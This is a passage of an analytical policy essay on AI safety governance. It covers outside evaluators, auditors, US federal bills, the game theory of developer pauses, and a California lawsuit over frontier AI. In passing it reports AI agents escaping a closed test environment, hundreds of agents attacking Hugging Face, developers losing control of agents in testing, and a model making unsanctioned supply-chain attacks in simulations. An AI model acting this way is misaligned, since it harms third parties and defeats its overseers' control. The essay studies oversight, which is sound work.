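Announcing that an AI model has crossed a threshold does not make it more capable, so the argument about bank runs hardly applies. Anthropic argues more convincingly that if it published what makes its research faster, other developers could speed up too, which would add to the danger the threshold is meant to warn about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious people. But a company that cared only about its trade secrets would make many of the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell which ones protect the public.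 The argument about speeding up rivals also applies more to methods than to results. Rivals learn little about how to speed up their research from the figure 1.97, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence; it judged the evidence in the report inadequate. An error like that is very hard to spot without the survey answers.

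Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing evidence would also let AI companies learn from each other's safety work, which legal and social obstacles make difficult to share privately. She adds that it would bring in scientists who gain less from faster progress than company employees do, and let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Her argument is more persuasive because her proposal would expose her own employer to the same scrutiny.

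Outsiders also need figures to press for action. Commercial fishermen could sue over red snapper because they knew both the anglers' limit and their estimated catch. People who wanted to press Anthropic about automated research had less information. In August the company said its acceleration was below 2, and in late September a system card put it at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. One indicator implied 1.97, but that figure became public only in November.

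### Middle courses

Developers could publish their estimate, its uncertainty and the threshold along with the verdict. In August, Anthropic could have reported that one indicator was about 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and that the true figure might be on either side. This would reveal very little about its methods and would have corrected the main fault in its public statement, so developers should take this step first. But a developer could choose the analysis that put the result furthest below the threshold, and METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. To prevent this, the developer would have to name its main method in advance and report how much the result changed under others.

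More people could see the confidential evidence. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If two teams analysed the same data separately and each published an estimate, the public could compare the estimates without seeing the data. But each additional team gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May through a connection it had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

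A right to disclose disagreement works much like Eurostat's reservations. METR was entitled to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Exercising this right reveals no trade secrets, but the right comes from METR's terms with Anthropic, and Anthropic could have vetoed a review published only 16 days earlier. A developer should include this right in its safety framework, so that it can't give the next evaluator weaker terms.

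In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish regular measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Outside evaluators would monitor the figures. These measurements would be useful background, but none directly measures the pace of progress, which the threshold depends on. An anonymous count like the FDIC's would not work because there are so few leading developers that readers could guess which ones it included.

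Developers could also release redacted evidence after a fixed delay. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. For AI, one year might be enough, because at the present pace time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and most details of how a company trained its older models would by then help its closest rivals much less. Less advanced developers might still benefit from those details, and anything useful to attackers would have to stay secret. But after the delay, outsiders could examine METR's reasons for its 80 per cent estimate and compare Anthropic's forecasts with what its models did.

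## Who could decide that a threshold has been crossed

METR could tell the public that Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out a crossing, but Anthropic's decision stood. An outsider that decides whether a threshold has been crossed needs access to the models and internal data, and enough skill to interpret them. It has to finish before the developer acts, which in Astra's case meant within four weeks. Its income and its staff's careers can't depend on the answer. It also needs the authority to make the response happen, even if the developer disagrees.

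### Greek deficits, the 737 MAX and clinical trials

Eurostat checked national deficit figures but had no right to inspect the accounts behind them. After an earlier round of false Greek figures, the European Commission asked in 2005 for something close to audit powers, and governments refused. Greece's statistical service answered to the finance ministry, whose performance it was measuring. Greece's new government revised the 2009 deficit upward, but the revised figure was still too low, and the deficit was eventually put at more than 15 per cent of output. In July 2010 governments gave Eurostat the right to examine a country's public accounts when its figures looked doubtful.

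Greece also made its statistical office independent and hired Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the International Monetary Fund, to run it. Eurostat accepted his figures without reservation, but formal independence did not protect him from people who disliked them. Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit. The courts eventually dropped that charge, but in 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for publishing the deficit figure without his board's approval.

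The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had the legal powers that Eurostat lacked, but it had too few staff. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf, with about 45 FAA staff overseeing some 1,500 of them. During development, Boeing, which was hurrying to match a new Airbus model, made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful. FAA staff who assessed the aircraft did not have complete information about the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

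After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that an uncorrected fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, later than China and the European Union did. It had the authority to act but no rule that made grounding the default. The case shows how delegation to manufacturers can fail when the manufacturer is racing a rival, although American airliners had flown very safely for decades under similar delegation.

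Clinical trials offer a more encouraging precedent. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians looks at the results while the trial is running and advises whether to stop. Repeated looks create a statistical problem. A committee that looked five times, and stopped whenever the difference reached the usual standard of significance, would wrongly stop about 14 per cent of trials of a treatment that does nothing. Many trials therefore demand stronger evidence at early looks. One common rule for five looks sets the line at

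z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

Here k is the number of the look, and z is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. The line falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Committees can depart from it, and they usually accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

In December 2006 a committee advised Pfizer to stop a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, in about 15,000 patients. Of those taking the drug, 82 had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that wide would arise less than once in 100 trials. Pfizer, which had spent about $800 million on the drug, stopped the trial the same day.

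The committee could only advise, and sponsors usually choose and pay the members. But most members have other jobs, and their fee doesn't depend on their advice. If a sponsor ignored them, doctors and ethics boards would be unwilling to continue, and a regulator could halt the trial. The committee also sees how the groups compare before the sponsor does. In AI, the developer sees everything first and chooses what to show the evaluator.

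### The candidates

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Speed | Independence | Power over the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal boards | Full | High | Days | Low | Advise or approve, within the company |
| Hired reviewers | By contract | High in their own field | Days, with early access | The client pays | None |
| METR and similar nonprofits | By agreement, sometimes deep | High | Weeks | METR takes no fee, but has social ties to the companies | None, but they can publish |
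| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | By agreement | High | Weeks to months | Public money | None |
| Its US counterpart, CAISI | By agreement | Growing | Depends on staffing | Public money, political leadership | Informal, through the White House |
| EU AI Office | Legal right | Can appoint outside experts | Unclear | Public money | Can restrict a model in the EU |
| Licensed private auditors | By law, if Congress acts | Mostly still to build | Depends on the market | Depends on who chooses and pays them | A regulator would act on their findings |
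| New federal regulator | By law, if Congress acts | Would have to hire | Depends on staffing | Public money, political leadership | Could block a release |

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would have established the center by law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

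### The UK institute's test of Astra

On 1 December AISI became the first government-backed body to support a developer's Critical rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network, Zero Energy, had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, one of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

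OpenAI's definition of Critical covers two abilities: finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy fits the second well but is less relevant to the first. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring what a model can do. The result is weaker because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models a head start.

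AISI's verdict came 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By then OpenAI had already released a successor, and at the present pace time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in 89 days. Other outside results came sooner. Irregular, a private security company, published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* within three days of the release. Astra's success rate on the company's hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any of the hardest set. On 28 September AISI separately reported that, in simulations, Astra made unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

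Outsiders can assess a model quickly when they have early access and a suitable test. In April, a model beat AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company for the first time, and AISI then had to build harder networks. A body that has to decide before a model's release would need a harder test ready before the model arrives.

The verdict had some practical use. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. But the verdict shows little about AISI's influence on developers, because it matched OpenAI's earlier decision. If AISI had judged a model Critical and OpenAI had rated it High, OpenAI would have been free to keep its own rating.

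### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

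The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November, which counts against the suspicion that friendship would silence it, although the disagreement was mild. METR's resources are small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team for the eleven-week study at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. More staff would help, but IndyMac's supervisor at times had 40 examiners at the bank and still acted too late.

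Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that test, but it can't assess Anthropic's internal work unless Anthropic grants it access.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices but the terms fall short of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say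 so.

These terms are better than none, but the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards and don't provide a second opinion on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

The White House has since added deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

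An evaluator also depends on employees who will speak to it. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

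The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs to protect secrets even from some of its evaluators' staff, and OpenAI has not published enough detail for anyone to judge the breach. But the researchers' fear that colleagues would now hesitate to speak is plausible under either account, because employees can't easily tell what they are allowed to say. The researchers addressed their letter to three oversight bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). One was the Safety Advisory Group, which gets its information from employees. A written list of what staff may tell a named evaluator, with legal protection for those who keep to it, would help both sides.

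### Public or private auditors

Merlin Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing regimes in other industries in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to check. Under public oversight, private firms could audit security and management and run tests that need only ordinary access. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. The nine regimes are a reasonable guide to dividing the work, but comparing institutions can't show which division would prevent more harm.

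*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, focuses more on how much an audit can establish than on who employs the auditor. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Most current reviews of AI companies are much closer to the bottom of that scale. A finding that can stop a release should rest on an audit nearer the top, because the developer would have more to gain from misleading the auditor.

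The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

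The same conflict of interest should arise in AI auditing, because an auditor who wants repeat business has the same reason to please the client. Rechecks are harder to copy, since two careful teams can disagree about whether a model is Critical in a way that a second measurement of a chimney would not settle. Random assignment would also be less effective with only a few qualified firms. Supporters of private auditing rely on market competition instead. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". That works only if outcomes occur often enough to expose a bad verifier, and catastrophic harm should almost never occur.

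The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to assess models before release would weaken if CAISI couldn't keep up. An overstretched agency would probably hand the work back to the companies, as the FAA did.

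### The three federal bills

Members of Congress have made three proposals for who could decide that a threshold has been crossed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who evaluates | What the developer must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
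| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government standards, with tests before internal or external use |

MONITOR has the clearest binding default, because a model stays unreleased until someone approves it. But a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and only SAFE's evaluators would test models before the company used them internally. FRONTIER would give its verifiers less to measure against. The July version already let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients, but the model would stay in use until an official acted.

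SAFE would come closest to bank supervision. Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take 18 months to start. At the present pace, time horizons would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

The choice of department also deserves some suspicion. Commerce exists largely to promote American business, and it reopened the red snapper season in 2017. Carrigan found that combining missions doesn't always make an agency worse, but the regulator would be safer if its head served a fixed term and every override had to be published.

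### Does independent determination carry over?

Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. This is a good reason not to let an auditor certify models as safe. It is a weaker objection to letting an outsider decide only whether the developer has ruled out a crossing. If the evidence is ambiguous, the developer has not ruled it out, and the response follows. This rule causes more false alarms, but someone has to decide under the same uncertainty anyway, and at present that is the developer, which also pays for the response.

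Giving an evaluator the power to decide that a threshold has been crossed can reduce its access to evidence. If METR could have imposed a burdensome response, Anthropic would have had a reason to leave its doubts about the factor of two out of the private report. Banks can't avoid a response by staying silent, because the law requires them to report. A body with the power to decide would need the same right to evidence, and penalties for withholding it, like the fine Spain paid for Valencia's false figures.

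An independent decider would not have changed every past decision. AISI agreed with OpenAI about Astra. On automated research, an outsider might have declared a crossing some months before Anthropic did, but the response would have been mild. The decision on GPT-5.3-Codex might well have been different, because it depended on what OpenAI's wording required, and an outsider would have had no stake in choosing the less demanding reading.

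Independent determination carries over to AI, and the case for it is stronger than in banking because the indicators leave more to judgement. But the body responsible needs real powers as well as the title. In the most promising design, specialist testers take the measurements, and a public regulator chooses the testers, pays them from a common fund and decides, by a deadline before training or release, whether a threshold has been crossed. If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer has to wait for its decision before going ahead. The regulator would oversee about five leading developers, compared with thousands of banks, though each assessment would be much harder.

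Before Congress acts, a developer could commit in its safety framework to treat a threshold as crossed if a named evaluator cannot rule out a crossing. Only the board could override that result, and it would have to do so publicly. The company could still repeal the rule, but it would have to do that publicly too.

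## Competition, law and the missing enforcer

A developer that publicly repeals its own rule risks little besides its reputation, and it is most tempted to do so when a rival is close behind. Game theory can show when a developer would keep a promise to pause despite that pressure.

### Two developers and a pause

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each developer can pause or continue. Both would rather pause together than race, but neither wants to pause alone. Two different sets of invented payoffs fit this description.

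| What happens | Payoff if a lead is worth more than a joint pause | Payoff if a joint pause is worth more than a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| It continues while its rival pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while its rival continues | 0 | 0 |

With the payoffs in the middle column, which make up the well-known prisoner's dilemma, continuing pays more whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore continue and get 1 each, although they could have had 3. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because each would break the agreement. An enforcer could change this by imposing a penalty F on a developer that breaks a joint pause. If the chance of catching it is d, the penalty works when

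4 − dF < 3, or dF > 1

With the payoffs in the right-hand column, a developer wants to pause as long as its rival does too. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability q, pausing is better when 3q > 2q + (1 − q), or when q is above one half. These developers need a trustworthy way to check on each other, but they don't need the threat of a fine to make them pause.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, rivals that expect to meet again may hold back. Suppose continuing alone is worth 4 points and pausing together is worth 3. A developer that breaks the pause gains 1 point now, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival never trusts it again. Keeping the pause is then the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If continuing alone is worth 8 points, that chance has to be at least 71 per cent. A developer that expects a lasting lead from its next model has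 a lot to gain now and few later rounds in which to lose, so it has less reason to hold back.

The companies' statements fit the right-hand column. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. But a developer that valued a lead above everything would also want its rivals to believe it held this view, so conduct is better evidence than statements.

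Developers also have unequal reasons to accept a pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for slowing it. A joint pause preserves the leader's position, so the company in second place has more reason to refuse.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would pause, alone if necessary, when it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It removed that language on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons. Its evidence about dangerous abilities had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might not be able to build the safeguards required at higher levels alone. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat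 the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic also reported that the policy had pushed it to build its ASL-3 safeguards, a burden it called reasonable. Rivals adopted similar promises while they were easy to keep. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it had to learn how much a pause would set it back.

In its place the company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments.

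Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to accept most of it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for careless rivals, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They still saw a loss, because a pause by a leading developer would have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing anything in return.

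Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Its defenders can point to that exception, but Anthropic had put it in a footnote, and the 2023 version was much narrower. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The charge seems to me fair for the 2023 promise and weaker for the text in force just before the change. Either way, the company withdrew the promise without any outsider having a say.

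In November Amodei called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would still stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise has no indicator or threshold, and Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

### Short pauses and long ones

Developers have nevertheless paused on their own. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Constantin reports that the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to the main training run of its next model. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

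Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time such steps would gain. In his group's model of AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI sped up its own development, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures depend on a speculative model, but the first illustrates why the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it slows a developer down.

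Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finding the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a rise is what one would expect if investors thought the delay would cost the company little or help its reputation.

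The two-choice game is therefore too simple, because developers can pause a little. They pause on their own when the pause is short or an incident has just frightened them. But no leading developer has yet stayed paused for months while a rival released better models, and a binding default would have to cover that case.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Two older industries tried to police themselves after disasters. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and in 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to accept. The program had no outside inspections at first, and the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

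*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government. Members improved no faster than other chemical companies, and some analyses suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than was usual in their line of business were more likely to join, which makes the comparison harder, though King and Lenox adjusted for this. *Does Industry Self-regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later compared similar plants and found that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent. All members could benefit from the programme's good reputation, even if they had done nothing to earn it.

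The nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, spend weeks at each plant and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives as a group, so an executive whose plant is badly run is embarrassed in front of the others.

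Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the chief executive and the president soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it. The operators' insurer also requires them to belong to INPO, and federal law makes every operator help pay for a serious accident at any reactor, currently more than $150 million per reactor.

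Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but every operator belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. The two bodies together also did not catch everything. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay.

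AI developers are more like the chemical companies than the nuclear operators. They set their own standards, no association can expel them from the market, and no law makes one developer pay for another's disaster. They also lack the protection from competition that nuclear operators had in the 1980s. Most utilities were regional monopolies, so they could close a plant for repairs without losing customers to a rival, and INPO never had to restrain companies that were racing each other.

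### What the law now enforces

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Act protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that prohibition was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

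The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it.

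| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
| Express power to withdraw a model? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

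The condition dF > 1 shows how much these fines could deter. Suppose that breaking a pause is worth $1 billion to a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion. California would have to prove 1,000 violations to take that gain away. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the developer if it thought the chance of having to pay was above two-thirds.

A deeper weakness of the American laws than the size of their fines is that they enforce what a developer has written, which gives it an incentive to write less to reduce its legal risk. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework but must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published separate documents for their legal duties, which may leave the more ambitious promises in their main policies beyond the law's reach. I have seen no evidence that SB 53 caused Anthropic's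 rewrite in February, which the company explained on other grounds.

### California sues OpenAI

The most serious attempt at enforcement so far relies on older law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

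These allegations are unproven and the case has barely begun. A defendant in California normally has to respond to a complaint within 30 days of receiving it, so OpenAI's answer may not be due until mid-December or later.

The complaint's cover cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair-competition law covers misleading statements, so a company that assures the public its tests are closely monitored can be sued if they aren't. This gives developers another reason to promise less. Nuisance law is a more promising substitute for an enforcer because it concerns the danger itself. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to remove the danger even if its framework doesn't require it.

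But a lawsuit can't act as a trigger. The state filed this one four months after the attack, and at the present pace time horizons more than double in four months. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, whereas a bank examiner can see a bank's loan book without suing.

### The shared limits

In late November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a measure and suggested that each developer adopt "common limits" based partly on it. In Kaplan's summary, a developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. Pachocki acknowledged, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Altman and Brockman then made the call for shared limits into company policy.

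Amodei published his outline for legislation on the same day. It would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, admit outside evaluators and submit to tests. It would also impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before companies could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

| Proposal | Number | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
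| OpenAI's shared limits | None yet | Nobody named | None stated |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | Anthropic | Loss of reputation |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | An agency could lengthen the wait | Government could block training or release |

OpenAI's proposal is an if-then commitment that doesn't specify the "if". Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That principle is sensible, but two companies could apply it to the same model and disagree. Kaplan, who objects to using loss as a limit, replied for Anthropic that he was eager to work on shared measures. So the two companies agree that there should be limits but have not yet agreed on what to measure.

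Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem because anyone can count days, but someone still has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland thinks such contested judgements are unavoidable when a government decides whether to block a model, but he would still give it that power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own risks. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. That would help an enforcer, because inspectors can measure computing use more easily than a model's abilities.

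Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they have obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points but doubts that liability alone would be enough. Keeping liability would at least allow suits like California's. Legislation would also help because competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

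None of this would bind a Chinese developer. Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that safety would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, an American enforcer can stop American companies from racing each other but can't end the race with China. It could still enforce a pause shorter than America's lead.

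### Can a default bind without an enforcer?

A company can copy half of a binding default on its own by making the response happen unless somebody stops it, and this is worth doing. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, doubt was enough to activate the ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI's monitoring rule calls for a pause if staff can't explain an alarm within 30 minutes. Rules like these counter hesitation and confusion, which were a large part of what went wrong among bank supervisors. They need no enforcer as long as the people in charge still want the result.

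The other half is that the party subject to the response can't cancel it, and no company can arrange that for itself. Anthropic's promise to pause was the firmest default in any safety framework, and the company withdrew it before it had to pause. I don't think better drafting would have saved it. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, both companies will sooner or later drop a default that puts them at a disadvantage. If they would rather pause together, an evaluator they both trust might be enough, so the November proposals are worth pursuing even before Congress acts. Nobody outside the companies can tell which game they are playing, and it may change with their managers or their finances.

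So binding defaults can work for AI without an enforcer only where the response is brief or demands little of the developer. If the response would make a developer lose its lead, someone with legal power over the developer has to enforce it, and the record of Responsible Care suggests that a shared code is a poor substitute. An enforcer doesn't guarantee the response, as Davis-Besse and the European deficit procedure show, but when a public body overrides a default, someone is accountable for the decision. If a developer voluntarily paused for several months while its rivals pulled ahead, that would be good evidence against this view.

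California could fill part of this gap without creating a new agency. It already requires developers to follow their frameworks and has an official who can sue. The legislature could also set minimum requirements for what a framework contains, let judges order a developer to carry out a promised halt, and delay any weakening of a framework by, say, 90 days. A developer could still drop a commitment to pause, but the change would take effect too late to avoid a pause that was about to fall due.
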